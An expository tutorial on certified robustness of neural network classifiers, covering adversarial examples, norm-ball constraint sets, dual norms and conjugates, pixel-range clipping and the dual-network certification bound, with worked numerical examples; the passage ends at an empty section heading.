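# The adversary's constraint set in certified robustness: norm balls and what else can be bounded

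## The adversary's constraint set and what a certificate proves

Certified robustness is the branch of machine learning that looks for mathematical proof that a classifier will keep its answer when somebody tampers with its input. A classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that sorts inputs into classes, such as photographs by the animal they show. Ordinary testing measures how often the classifier is right on a sample of inputs. A robustness certificate proves that, for one particular input, the classifier gives the same answer on every altered version that an adversary may choose from a stated set. Most of the difficulty of the subject comes from the size and shape of that set and whether anyone can compute with it.

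### Adversarial examples

The field exists because neural networks are fragile in a way that ordinary testing had missed. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) used numerical optimisation to search for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make a network give a wrong answer of their choosing. They found one for every image they tried, in every network they studied. In one batch, the altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but the network classified them all as "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They named such inputs adversarial examples. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certification, reports that Battista Biggio and colleagues showed, also in 2013, that an attacker could evade older kinds of classifier in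 much the same way. Research on the phenomenon continues, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) introduces it with a picture of a panda that the network labels correctly and a near-identical picture that it gets wrong.

Random noise is far less harmful than adversarial changes. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset that people could hardly read them, and the classifier was still right 51% of the time. Adversarial changes about a sixteenth as large reduced its accuracy to zero. An adversary will pick the worst disturbance, and we learn little about it by testing random ones.

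### Scores, margins and the constraint set

An image enters a network as a list of n numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The network turns the list into one score per class (the literature calls these scores logits), and its answer is the class with the highest score. Write x for the input, f_k(x) for the score of class k, and y for the true class. The margin of the true class over a rival class j is

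f_y(x) − f_j(x).

If a classifier gives "panda" a score of 7.1 and "gibbon" 4.6, the margin of panda over gibbon is 2.5. The classifier predicts "panda" as long as panda's margin over every other class is positive, so an adversary has to reduce at least one of these margins to zero or below.

Robustness is only meaningful if the adversary is limited. An adversary free to make any change could replace the panda with a real photograph of a gibbon, and the classifier should then change its answer. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made the limit an explicit part of the problem by attaching to each data point a set of allowed perturbations that "formalizes the manipulative power of the adversary". Here, the constraint set B(x) is the set of all inputs that the adversary may substitute for x. Some papers call it the perturbation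 set or the threat model.

To certify x is to show that the smallest margin over the whole constraint set is positive, for every rival:

min over z in B(x) of [ f_y(z) − f_j(z) ] > 0, for every class j ≠ y.

Li, Xie and Li (2020) put the problem in this form in *SoK*, a survey of the field. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still uses it, with all the score differences stacked into one vector. A ten-class problem involves nine minimisations per image. A proof that covers a set also covers every subset of it, so anyone who cannot handle B(x) may instead use a larger set that contains it and is easier to handle, though the proof may then fail to certify a safe input.

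A certificate does not prove that the network's answer is right. In use, nobody knows the true class, so y must be the class the network predicted. Brau and colleagues point out that if the network has mistaken the panda for a gibbon, a certificate guarantees only that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The proof also does not cover other photographs, or altered images just outside B(x).

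### The ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls

In most of the literature, B(x) is a norm ball, the set of all inputs z within distance ε of x. The distance is the size of the change d = z − x, measured by a norm. Three norms account for nearly all of the work.

| Ball | Size of the change | Most that one number can move, if the rest stay put | Most that all n numbers can move, if they move equally |
|---|---|---|---|
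| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | ε | ε/n |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | ε | ε/√n |
| ℓ∞ | largest absolute change | ε | ε |

The ℓ1 ball limits the total absolute change across all pixels, which the adversary can concentrate conspicuously in a few pixels or spread thinly over all of them. The ℓ2 ball contains every point within a given straight-line distance of the original image. Because this distance is calculated from squared changes, small changes add little to it, and the adversary can alter many pixels slightly while staying well within the limit. The ℓ∞ ball limits each pixel value separately, so the adversary can change every pixel by the maximum amount at once. For an image of two pixels, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls are a diamond, a disc and a square.

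The differences grow with the number of pixels. A picture from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so n = 3,072. With ε = 1, an adversary in either the ℓ1 or the ℓ2 ball can move one colour value over its entire range. If the adversary instead moves all the values equally, the ℓ1 ball allows about a twelfth of one brightness step (out of 255) for each, which is too small for an 8-bit image file to record, and the ℓ2 ball allows between four and five steps. The ℓ∞ adversary can produce any picture, including a blank one. A radius can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known, and practical ℓ∞ radii are small. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) uses radii of 2/255 and 8/255 for its CIFAR-10 networks, or two and eight brightness steps per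 colour value. Even so, the corners of the 8/255 ball lie at an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74 from its centre.

Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1, a condition that Szegedy and colleagues imposed from the start. The true constraint set is the part of the ball within that range, and a proof for the whole ball covers it.

### Attacks and certificates

An attack searches B(x) for an input at which some margin is no longer positive. The usual method, projected gradient descent, repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that most increases the network's error, and returns to the nearest point in B(x) whenever a step leaves it. Finding one bad point shows that the classifier is not robust at x, but failing to find one shows very little. Mądry and colleagues, whose defence trains the network against this same attack, concede that nobody can be certain a given attack has found the worst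 point.

The history of defences supports this. Defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, built three new attacks that succeeded on 100% of the images they tried against distilled networks. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, called the situation an arms race and observed that new attacks had broken many of the defences in papers at the latest ICLR, a leading conference, before the review period ended.

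A successful attack on x gives an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and a certificate gives a lower bound. Likewise, over a whole test set, attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. Brau and colleagues give 74% as the best robust accuracy measured with attacks on CIFAR-10. A better attack could lower that number, but it could not lower a certified accuracy, provided the proof is sound.

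### Sound, complete and probabilistic methods

A verifier is a program that tries to decide whether a certificate exists. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, use the two standard terms for judging one. A verifier is sound if every input it declares robust is robust, and complete if it declares every robust input robust. Either property is trivial to get alone. A program that never declares anything robust is sound. As Szász and colleagues note, a program that declares an input robust whenever an attack on it fails is complete. Certification is meant to replace failed attacks as evidence of robustness, so a verifier that can't have both properties should give up completeness.

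For ReLU networks, which alternate linear steps with the function max(0, t), exact verification is NP-complete, so every known algorithm can become impractically slow on the hardest cases as networks grow. Li and colleagues cite a result that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee to certify even a fixed fraction of the true safe radius. Incomplete verifiers therefore compute a lower bound on the smallest margin. If the bound is positive, the certificate holds. If it is negative, either the input is not robust or the bound is too loose, and the result does not show which. Wong and Kolter's method is incomplete in this way, since it flags every adversarial example within the ball, along with some harmless inputs. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, describe their method as "sound but incomplete".

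Complete verifiers have improved a great deal, mostly through branch and bound, which divides a problem into smaller ones until a quickly computed bound settles each piece, but they still run out of time on some problems. Ladner and colleagues tested α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition, on six networks trained specifically to be easy to certify. With 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 verification tasks, it left 2,994 undecided. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, one network classified 83.54% of the test images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, with 6.58% of the images undecided. A wider version was more accurate, at 85.37%, but its certified accuracy was only 60.28%, and the verifier timed out on 14.33% of the images. The wider network may be no less robust than the narrow one, because certified accuracy depends on the verifier as well as the network. At radius 8/255,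 the best of these networks reached a certified accuracy of 35.49%.

Soundness is also harder to maintain in code than to prove on paper. The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for an incorrect one, yet in 2026 eight of the thirteen tools returned at least one answer in the main track that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Szász and colleagues raise a deeper objection: verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network rounds, and may round differently on different machines. They built networks with hidden behaviour triggered only by a particular machine's rounding, and none of the verifiers they tested detected it. With few exceptions, the guarantees in the rest of the literature are about the ideal network.

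The guarantees so far have been deterministic, meaning that a sound verifier never certifies a non-robust input. Randomised smoothing gives a slightly weaker, probabilistic guarantee. It builds a smoothed classifier, which returns the answer that a base classifier gives most often when random noise is added to the input. The certificate depends on how much more often the base classifier gives that answer than any other. Nobody can compute these frequencies exactly for a large network, so one has to estimate them from samples. An unlucky sample can lead to a false certificate, and greater confidence requires more samples. In the definition of Li and colleagues, a probabilistic verifier must decline to certify a non-robust input with at least some fixed probability, such as 99.9%. This probability comes entirely from the sampling. When the estimate is good, the certificate covers every point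 of B(x), not just 99.9% of them, as a deterministic certificate would.

### How the norm ball became the standard

Szegedy and colleagues measured their changes in ℓ2. They needed some measure of closeness to test the common assumption that all images within a small enough radius of a training image should get the same label. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an argument for ℓ∞ in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and discard anything finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than this in every pixel. Such changes can still add up. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, an adversary who moves every input by ε in the worst direction shifts the score by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though each pixel moves by only ε.

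The limited precision of cameras is a good argument for very small radii. It fits the best-known picture in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", where ε = 0.007, the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, was enough to change the answer of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier of the time. The paper's MNIST experiments used ε = 0.25, a quarter of the whole range, and produced error rates of 99.9% on a simple linear classifier and 89.4% on a deeper network. Camera precision cannot justify that radius. The paper defends it on the grounds that the digits are essentially ink or no ink and people can still read them, so from early on the shape of the ball was better justified than its size.

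After that, researchers kept using norm balls in large part out of habit. Carlini and Wagner adopted ℓ2, ℓ∞ and a count of altered pixels largely because earlier papers had, while saying that no distance matches human perception perfectly and declining to choose among the three. Mądry and colleagues took the ℓ∞ ball as a natural choice and left richer notions of similarity to future research. Wong and Kolter kept the ℓ∞ ball when they certified deep networks, and noted that any other ℓp ball would change only one term of their bound, replacing one dual norm with another. By then the ball was mathematically convenient as well as customary, even though other researchers had already fooled classifiers with rotated and rescaled images. The 2026 competition report still gives an image, a value of ε and a time limit as its example of a typical verification task.

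The definition of a certificate does not require B(x) to be a norm ball. B(x) could contain every rotation of the panda by up to ten degrees, or every photograph of the same panda in different weather, and the inequality to prove would be the same. Dvijotham and colleagues wrote the problem for a general set of inputs in 2018, but they had to put a condition on the set before they could compute a certificate.

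## The conjugate of a set and the dual norm of an L-p ball

The condition is that we can find, or at least bound, the largest value that a linear function takes on the set B(x). A linear function multiplies each number z_i of an input z by a weight ν_i and adds up the products, which is written νᵀz. Its largest value over B(x) is called the conjugate of the set. Norm balls are convenient largely because their conjugate has a short exact formula.

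### From functions to sets

The word "conjugate" comes from convex analysis, where it first applies to functions. The Fenchel conjugate of a function f is another function, f∗, which takes a list of weights ν and returns

f∗(ν) = max over z of [ νᵀz − f(z) ].

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) starts from this definition. When z is a single number, νz is a straight line with slope ν, and f∗(ν) is the line's greatest height above the graph of f. If f(z) = z² and ν = 4, the height 4z − z² peaks at z = 2, so f∗(4) = 4.

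A set B becomes a function by way of its indicator function I_B, which equals 0 at every point of B and infinity everywhere else. Put I_B in place of f. At any point outside B the bracket is minus infinity, so that point can never give the maximum. Inside B the bracket is just νᵀz. The conjugate of the indicator function is therefore

σ(ν) = max over z in B of νᵀz.

Many books call σ the support function of B. In two dimensions, a ruler at right angles to ν can slide in the direction of ν until it is about to leave B. The value of νᵀz along the ruler is then σ(ν).

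A certificate bounds the smallest value of a margin. We can write this minimum using σ, because the smallest value of νᵀz over B is −σ(−ν). An overestimate of σ, like a larger constraint set, is safe to use in a certificate because it can only lower the resulting bound.

### The formula for a ball

Let B be the ball of radius ε around x, and write each of its points as z = x + d, where d is a change of norm at most ε. Then νᵀz = νᵀx + νᵀd, and the adversary controls only the second term. Doubling ε doubles the largest νᵀd available, so this maximum is ε times the largest value of νᵀd over changes of norm at most 1. That value is the dual norm of ν, with the symbol ‖ν‖∗. Hence

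σ(ν) = νᵀx + ε‖ν‖∗.

So far this holds for every norm, simply because of how the dual norm is defined. It only helps if somebody can compute ‖ν‖∗, and for the ℓp norms Hölder's inequality makes that easy:

νᵀd ≤ ‖ν‖q ‖d‖p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The inequality pairs ℓ∞ with ℓ1, and ℓ2 with itself. The sum νᵀd is at most the sum of the products |ν_i||d_i|. Replacing every |d_i| with the largest of them gives the bound ‖ν‖₁‖d‖∞, and replacing every |ν_i| with the largest gives ‖ν‖∞‖d‖₁. For ℓ2, νᵀd equals ‖ν‖₂‖d‖₂ times the cosine of the angle between ν and d, which is at most 1. So when ‖d‖p is at most ε, no change can add more than ε‖ν‖q.

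To finish the proof, we need a change that adds exactly this much. Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, list one for each norm, because attacks use them as steps:

- For ℓ∞, move every number by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. The gain is ε times the sum of the |ν_i|, or ε‖ν‖₁.
- For ℓ2, move along ν itself, with d = εν/‖ν‖₂. The gain is ε‖ν‖₂.
- For ℓ1, spend all of ε on the number whose weight is largest in absolute value. The gain is ε‖ν‖∞.

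*Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives a maximiser for general p that moves each number in proportion to |ν_i|^(q − 1). It also notes that the ℓ1 maximiser is not unique when several weights tie for the largest, since the adversary can split the change among them in any proportion.

Take x = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), ν = (3, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1. At the centre, νᵀx = 1.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.

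| Ball | Dual norm of ν | Change that maximises νᵀz | σ(ν) | Smallest νᵀz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| ℓ2 | √14 ≈ 3.742 | (0.080, −0.053, 0.027) | 1.374 | 0.626 |
| ℓ1 | 3 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 1.3 | 0.7 |

Verifiers still rely on this formula. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) first finds linear bounds on a network's outputs, then computes a number from each by evaluating it at the centre and adding or subtracting ε times the q-norm of its weights. *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) starts from balls stretched to a different radius along each axis. For these balls, one multiplies each weight by the radius of its axis before taking the q-norm, and the rest of the proof is the same.

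### Exact certificates for linear classifiers

A linear classifier gives class k the score w_kᵀx + b_k, where w_k is a list of weights and b_k a constant. The margin of the true class y over a rival j is then also linear, with weights ν = w_y − w_j, and its smallest value over the ball is

(margin at x) − ε‖w_y − w_j‖∗.

This result is exact. If it is positive for every rival, the classifier is robust at x. If it is zero or negative for some rival, the change that produces it is an adversarial example. The formula is therefore both sound and complete for linear classifiers, and it takes little compute.

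Suppose that ν = (3, −2, 1) in a two-class problem and the margin at x, including the constants, is 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the smallest margin is 0.2 in the ℓ1 ball and about 0.126 in the ℓ2 ball, so both certificates hold. In the ℓ∞ ball it is −0.1, which the adversary reaches with the input (0.4, 0.6, 0.4). Dividing the margin at x by the dual norm of ν gives the distance from x to the nearest point where the two classes tie, which is about 0.083 in ℓ∞, 0.134 in ℓ2 and 0.167 in ℓ1.

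Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, extended this division to any classifier with smooth scores. They replace the weight difference with the difference between the gradients of the two scores, which can vary from point to point, and apply Hölder's inequality at each point on the straight line from x to the altered input. The certified distance is then the margin divided by the largest q-norm of the gradient difference in a surrounding ball, capped at the ball's radius. For a linear classifier the gradient is constant and the bound is exact. Otherwise the bound is usually pessimistic, because it assumes that the margin shrinks along the whole path at the steepest rate found anywhere in the ball. On networks with one hidden layer, this local bound gave guarantees up to eight times as large as those from a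 single bound for the whole input space.

The term ε‖ν‖∗ also affects training. An ℓ∞ adversary reduces a linear model's margin by ε‖ν‖₁, so training against it penalises the sum of the weights' absolute values. Wong and Kolter note that this was already well known in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must stay valid when the data are slightly wrong.

In *Robust Optimization*, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski examine PILOT4, a standard test problem with 1,000 variables. One of its constraints requires a weighted sum to be at least 23.4, and the computed optimum meets it exactly. They suppose that every coefficient but one is accurate only to 0.1%. The adversary chooses the coefficients within those limits, and the computed solution supplies the weights. The uncertain terms have a total absolute size of about 104,900, so errors of 0.1% can lower the sum by about 104.9, or 450%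 of the required value. Random errors within the same limits broke the constraint half the time, with an average violation of 125%. Only seven of the uncertain terms are non-zero, so random errors cancel little. With thousands of terms of similar size, as in an image, the worst-case error would grow in proportion to the number of terms, but the typical random error only in proportion to the square root of that number.

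### The same ε in different norms

The dual norm also shows how far an adversary can shift the score with a given ε. If all n weights have the same size m, the ℓ∞ adversary can shift the score by εmn, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, but the ℓ2 adversary can shift it only by εm√n and the ℓ1 adversary only by εm. On a CIFAR-10 image, where n = 3,072, the ℓ∞ adversary can therefore shift the score about 55 times as far as an ℓ2 adversary with the same ε, and 3,072 times as far as an ℓ1 adversary. If only one weight is non-zero, all three can shift it equally far. The gap therefore depends on the classifier as well as the dimension, and it is widest when the weights are all the same size.

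Researchers compensate by using different radii. Croce and Hein give 8/255 as the standard radius for ℓ∞ and 0.5 for ℓ2, and use 12 for ℓ1. If every weight has magnitude m, these radii allow shifts of about 96m, 28m and 12m on a CIFAR-10 image, so the ℓ∞ adversary is the strongest. If only one weight is non-zero, the shifts are 0.03m, 0.5m and 12m, and the order reverses. No choice of radii therefore makes the three balls allow equal shifts for every classifier.

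Treating one ball as if it were another can make a bound much looser. The smallest ℓ∞ box around an ℓ2 ball has the same ε, but its corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. A proof for the box covers the ball, but the term ε‖ν‖₂ becomes ε‖ν‖₁, which can be √n times as large. *SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes the poor results of leading verifiers against ℓ2 adversaries to this substitution. On a CIFAR-10 network with 2.47 million parameters, three verifiers that bound the network's non-linear steps over the box reached certified accuracies of 2.5%, 5.0% and 6.0%. A method that derived those bounds from the ball itself reached 63.5%.

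### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

The 12m for a single weight is impossible in a real image, because the adversary would have to move one pixel value by twelve times its entire range. The clipped ball is the part of the ball within the pixel range. For each pixel value x_i, r_i is the room left in the direction that raises νᵀz, which is 1 − x_i if ν_i is positive and x_i if ν_i is negative.

The clipped ℓ∞ ball is still a box. As Liang and colleagues (2023) write in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness*, the two limits on each change combine into one interval, from the larger of −ε and −x_i to the smaller of ε and 1 − x_i. The numbers remain independent of one another, so the conjugate still has a closed form:

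σ(ν) = νᵀx + sum over i of |ν_i| · min(ε, r_i).

Croce and Hein prove that the adversary's best plan in the clipped ℓ1 ball is to push the input value with the largest absolute weight to its limit, then the one with the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches ε. They calculate that, for images with random pixel values, this greedy plan changes more than 2ε values on average, or over 24 at the usual radius, compared with one value without clipping.

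The clipped ℓ2 ball requires a search, but over only one unknown, however many pixels there are. Moving a number slightly further from x_i adds to the sum of squared changes, which is bounded, by an amount proportional to the distance already moved. At the optimum, the gain per unit added to that sum must be the same for every number that still has room to move, so each of these changes by λν_i for some common factor λ. The other numbers stop at their limits. The total change grows with λ, so the adversary raises λ until the change has length ε or no useful room remains. Hein and Andriushchenko solved the reverse problem of finding the smallest change within the pixel range that makes a linear classifier switch classes. Their method sorts the numbers by the point at which each reaches its limit, and takes time proportional to n log n for any of the three norms.

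The search is even simpler in a binarised network, whose weights are all 0, 1 or −1, because every input value with a non-zero weight is equally useful to the adversary. *On Integer Programming for the Binarized Neural Network Verification Problem* (2025) treats pixels that move in whole brightness steps. It uses binary search to find the largest number of steps that all the useful pixels can take within the ℓ2 limit, with each pixel stopping if it reaches 0 or 1. It then gives one extra step to as many pixels as the limit allows.

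If ν = (3, −2, 1) and ε = 0.1 stay the same but the first pixel is brighter, so that x = (0.95, 0.5, 0.5), clipping lets that pixel rise by only 0.05.

| Ball | Largest gain, ignoring the pixel range | Largest gain within the range | Gain from cutting the unclipped change down to the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| ℓ2 | 0.374 | 0.344 | 0.284 |
| ℓ1 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

Ignoring the range gives numbers that are too high, which is safe. The last column shows an unsafe shortcut, which takes the worst change for the whole ball and cuts off whatever leaves the range. In ℓ2 and ℓ1 this leaves part of the adversary's allowance unused, so a certificate based on it would underestimate the adversary and could be false.

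The first column can also be tightened without solving for the optimum. *Deriving robust counterparts of nonlinear uncertain inequalities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and Vial, 2012) uses a general rule for the overlap of two convex sets. For any split ν = u + w, the conjugate of one set at u plus the conjugate of the other at w is an upper bound on the conjugate of the overlap at ν, and the best split gives the exact value. Here u goes with the ball and w with the full pixel range, whose conjugate is the sum of the positive entries of w. Setting w = 0 gives the unclipped formula. In the ℓ2 example, moving about 1.71 of the first weight to the pixel range lowers the bound on νᵀz from 2.724 to the exact 2.694.

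How much a certificate loses by ignoring the valid pixel range depends on the image and the norm. It loses nothing on a mid-grey pixel at a small ℓ∞ radius. A black pixel can't get darker, so if half the weights on a black background are positive and half are negative, clipping halves the background's contribution to the ℓ∞ worst case. The loss can be much larger in ℓ1, where the unclipped adversary puts the whole perturbation on one pixel.

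For attacks, mishandling the pixel range has the opposite effect and makes a classifier look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein found that earlier ℓ1 attacks projected first onto the ball and then onto the pixel range. The resulting image was often closer to the original than necessary, so the attacks could not reach part of the constraint set. Their corrected attack showed that earlier work had overestimated ℓ1 robustness. Liang and colleagues prove that the two-step projection is exact for ℓ∞ and show that it can fail for ℓ2.

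Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks*, illustrate why the pixel range matters so much in ℓ1. They consider an adversary who may set any t pixels to any allowed value. When the image is mid-grey, an ℓ1 ball clipped to the pixel range gives the exact worst case for a linear function, which is the sum of the t largest single-pixel gains. The unclipped ball gives t times the largest gain. With weights (3, −2, 1), mid-grey pixels and t = 2, the clipped ball gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5 and the unclipped ball gives 2 × 1.5 = 3. Yet the two sets have almost the same volume, and the relative difference shrinks exponentially as the number of pixels grows. The excess volume lies in thin corners that stick far out of the pixel range, and a linear function always reaches its maximum over the unclipped ball at a corner.

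## Why the certificate needs a conjugate that can be bounded

For a linear classifier, one value of σ per rival class gives the exact smallest margin. A deep network's margin is not linear in the input, so σ does not apply to it directly. Wong and colleagues therefore construct a linear function of the input that never exceeds the margin on the constraint set. The smallest value of that function, which σ gives, is a lower bound on the smallest margin. Their construction also uses σ at the hidden layers, so the choice of set affects the bound there as well as in the final formula.

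### The dual bound

Write a₁ for the input z, and a_{i+1} = f_i(a_i) for the result of each later step, up to a_k, the list of class scores. Each f_i is one layer, either a linear step or a ReLU. Let c be the list with 1 at the true class, −1 at the rival and 0 elsewhere, so that cᵀa_k is the margin. The adversary's problem is to

minimise cᵀa_k, subject to a₁ in B(x) and a_{i+1} = f_i(a_i) for every i.

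We can move the constraints into the objective by adding the indicator function I_B(a₁) and, for each layer, an indicator function that equals 0 when a_{i+1} = f_i(a_i) and infinity otherwise. The minimum stays the same, because any values that violate a constraint make the objective infinite.

Infinite penalties are awkward to compute with, so the method replaces the ones on the layers with linear terms. Choose any lists of weights ν₁, …, ν_k, one list for each a_i. (From here on, ν₁ is a whole list, with one weight for each input number.) Whenever the layers obey their rules,

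cᵀa_k = (c + ν_k)ᵀa_k − ν₁ᵀa₁ + sum over i from 1 to k − 1 of [ ν_iᵀa_i − ν_{i+1}ᵀf_i(a_i) ].

This holds because f_i(a_i) is just a_{i+1}, so all the terms containing ν cancel.

Now let the adversary cheat, by choosing a different value of a_i in each term where it appears. The extra freedom can only lower the minimum, so whatever we compute is still a lower bound on the true smallest margin. This is weak duality, and it splits one hard problem into separate easy ones:

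- The term (c + ν_k)ᵀa_k has no lower limit unless its weights are all zero, which forces ν_k = −c.
- The input term is the smallest value of −ν₁ᵀz over B(x), which is −σ(ν₁).
- Each layer contributes at least −H_i, where H_i is any upper bound on the largest value of ν_{i+1}ᵀf_i(a_i) − ν_iᵀa_i.

Together they give the certificate:

smallest margin ≥ −σ(ν₁) − (H₁ + … + H_{k−1}).

Every choice of the remaining weights gives a valid bound, though some choices give much better ones than others.

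In the main text, Wong and colleagues take B(x) to be a norm ball, so that −σ(ν₁) becomes −ν₁ᵀx − ε‖ν₁‖∗. The derivation before that substitution doesn't depend on the shape of the set, so their appendix allows any input constraint "so long as its conjugate can be bounded". An upper bound on σ is enough because σ enters with a minus sign, so an overestimate can only lower the certified margin.

### Linear layers and ReLUs

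For a linear layer f(a) = Wa + b, the expression to bound is ν_{i+1}ᵀ(Wa + b) − ν_iᵀa. Setting ν_i = Wᵀν_{i+1} cancels the terms in a and leaves H_i = ν_{i+1}ᵀb, so linear layers add no looseness of their own.

A ReLU works on one number at a time. Suppose we know its input a lies between ℓ and u. If u ≤ 0, the output is always zero, and we set ν_i = 0. If ℓ ≥ 0, the output equals the input, and we set ν_i = ν_{i+1}. In both cases H_i = 0 and the treatment is exact.

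The difficult case is a unit whose input can have either sign. Here Wong and colleagues set ν_i = s·ν_{i+1}, with s = u/(u − ℓ), and the expression becomes ν_{i+1}·(max(0, a) − s·a). The bracket is zero at a = 0 and rises linearly on each side to −sℓ at a = ℓ and a = u. The maximum of the whole expression is therefore −ℓν_i if ν_i is positive, and zero if ν_i is negative.

Wong and Kolter had reached the same numbers by geometry. They replace the graph of the ReLU with its usual linear relaxation, the triangle with corners (ℓ, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph forms two sides of the triangle, and a line of slope s forms the third. The triangle allows outputs above the ReLU's true output, and the gap is largest at a = 0, where it is −ℓu/(u − ℓ). A narrower range [ℓ, u] makes the triangle thinner, and no triangle is needed if the range stays on one side of zero.

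The weights can now be computed one layer at a time, working backwards from ν_k = −c. Each linear layer multiplies them by its transposed weight matrix, and each ReLU multiplies them by 0, 1 or s. Wong and Kolter call this a dual network and point out that it is almost the same as backpropagation, the backward pass that computes gradients in ordinary training. One pass gives the bound for one rival class, without a general-purpose optimiser. Wong and colleagues extended the method to networks in which a layer also feeds layers further on. The dual network then has the same extra connections, in reverse.

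When ν_{i+1} is negative, any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound. Wong and Kolter fix it at s partly for convenience, because this keeps the whole backward pass linear. α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition, uses gradient ascent to improve these slopes. According to Ladner and colleagues, it tightens the bounds on the hidden layers and on the output together.

### Intermediate bounds

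The limits ℓ and u, called the intermediate bounds, come from the same constraint set. A unit in the first hidden layer computes wᵀz + b before its ReLU, so its range over B(x) runs from b − σ(−w) to b + σ(w). For a unit in the second layer, Wong and Kolter treat its input as the network's output and apply the dual bound, using the ranges already found for the first layer. They repeat this through the last layer.

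Overestimates of σ are safe here too, because a range that is too wide still contains every value the unit can take. But they loosen the certificate more here than in the final formula, because a wide range can make a ReLU that never switches appear to switch, which loosens every later range.

### A network with two inputs

A network small enough to work by hand shows how much this matters. It has two hidden units:

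h₁ = z₁ + z₂, h₂ = z₁ − z₂, margin = relu(h₁) − relu(h₂) + 1,

where relu(t) = max(0, t). The original input is x = (1, 0.5), with a margin of 1.5 − 0.5 + 1 = 2. The inputs are plain numbers here, with no pixel range to respect.

Suppose first that the adversary can move each input by up to 0.6, so the constraint set is an ℓ∞ ball. Then z₁ lies between 0.4 and 1.6 and z₂ between −0.1 and 1.1, so the sum h₁ is always positive. If h₂ is positive or zero, the margin simplifies to 2z₂ + 1, which is at least 0.8. If h₂ is negative, z₂ is larger than z₁ and the margin is z₁ + z₂ + 1, which is above 1.8. The true minimum is therefore 0.8, which the adversary reaches at (0.4, −0.1), among other points.

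Now suppose instead that the adversary may only add the same number t to both inputs, with t between −0.6 and 0.6. For an image, this would be a uniform change of brightness. The conjugate of this set is also simple:

σ(ν) = νᵀx + 0.6·|sum of the entries of ν|.

A common shift leaves the difference h₂ fixed at 0.5, so the margin is 2 + 2t. Its minimum is again 0.8, at the same point (0.4, −0.1). The method gives different certificates for the two adversaries, even though this network has the same worst-case margin against both.

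| Step | ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.6 | Common shift of at most 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Range of h₁ | 0.3 to 2.7 | 0.3 to 2.7 |
| Range of h₂ | −0.7 to 1.7 | 0.5 only |
| Slope used for relu(h₂) | 1.7/2.4 ≈ 0.708 | 1 |
| ν₁ | (−0.292, −1.708) | (0, −2) |
| σ(ν₁) | 0.054 | 0.2 |
| Sum of the H terms | −1 + 0.496 = −0.504 | −1 |
| Certified margin | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| True smallest margin | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The −1 in the H terms comes from the constant in the margin, and the 0.496 (0.7 × 0.708) comes from the triangle relaxation. For the shift, h₂ never changes sign, so it needs no relaxation and the bound is exact.

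In this network, the whole improvement comes from using the smaller set at the hidden layer, so changing only the formula in the input term does not help. Suppose we keep the ball's ranges for h₁ and h₂ and use the shift's σ only in the input term. Both entries of ν₁ are negative, so the absolute value of their sum equals the sum of their absolute values, and σ(ν₁) is 0.054 as before. The certified margin is still 0.45.

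The difference can determine whether a certificate exists. If the constant in the margin were 0.5 instead of 1, the true minimum would be 0.3 for both sets. The method would certify 0.3 for the shift, but its bound for the ball would be −0.05, so it would certify nothing there.

Branch and bound can repair the ball's certificate by treating h₂ ≥ 0 and h₂ ≤ 0 as separate cases. In each case relu(h₂) is linear. The bounds over the ball are 0.8 and 1.3, and the smaller, 0.8, is the exact answer. One split is enough here, but a real network may have thousands of units that can switch, and the number of cases can double with each one.

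### The same condition in other methods

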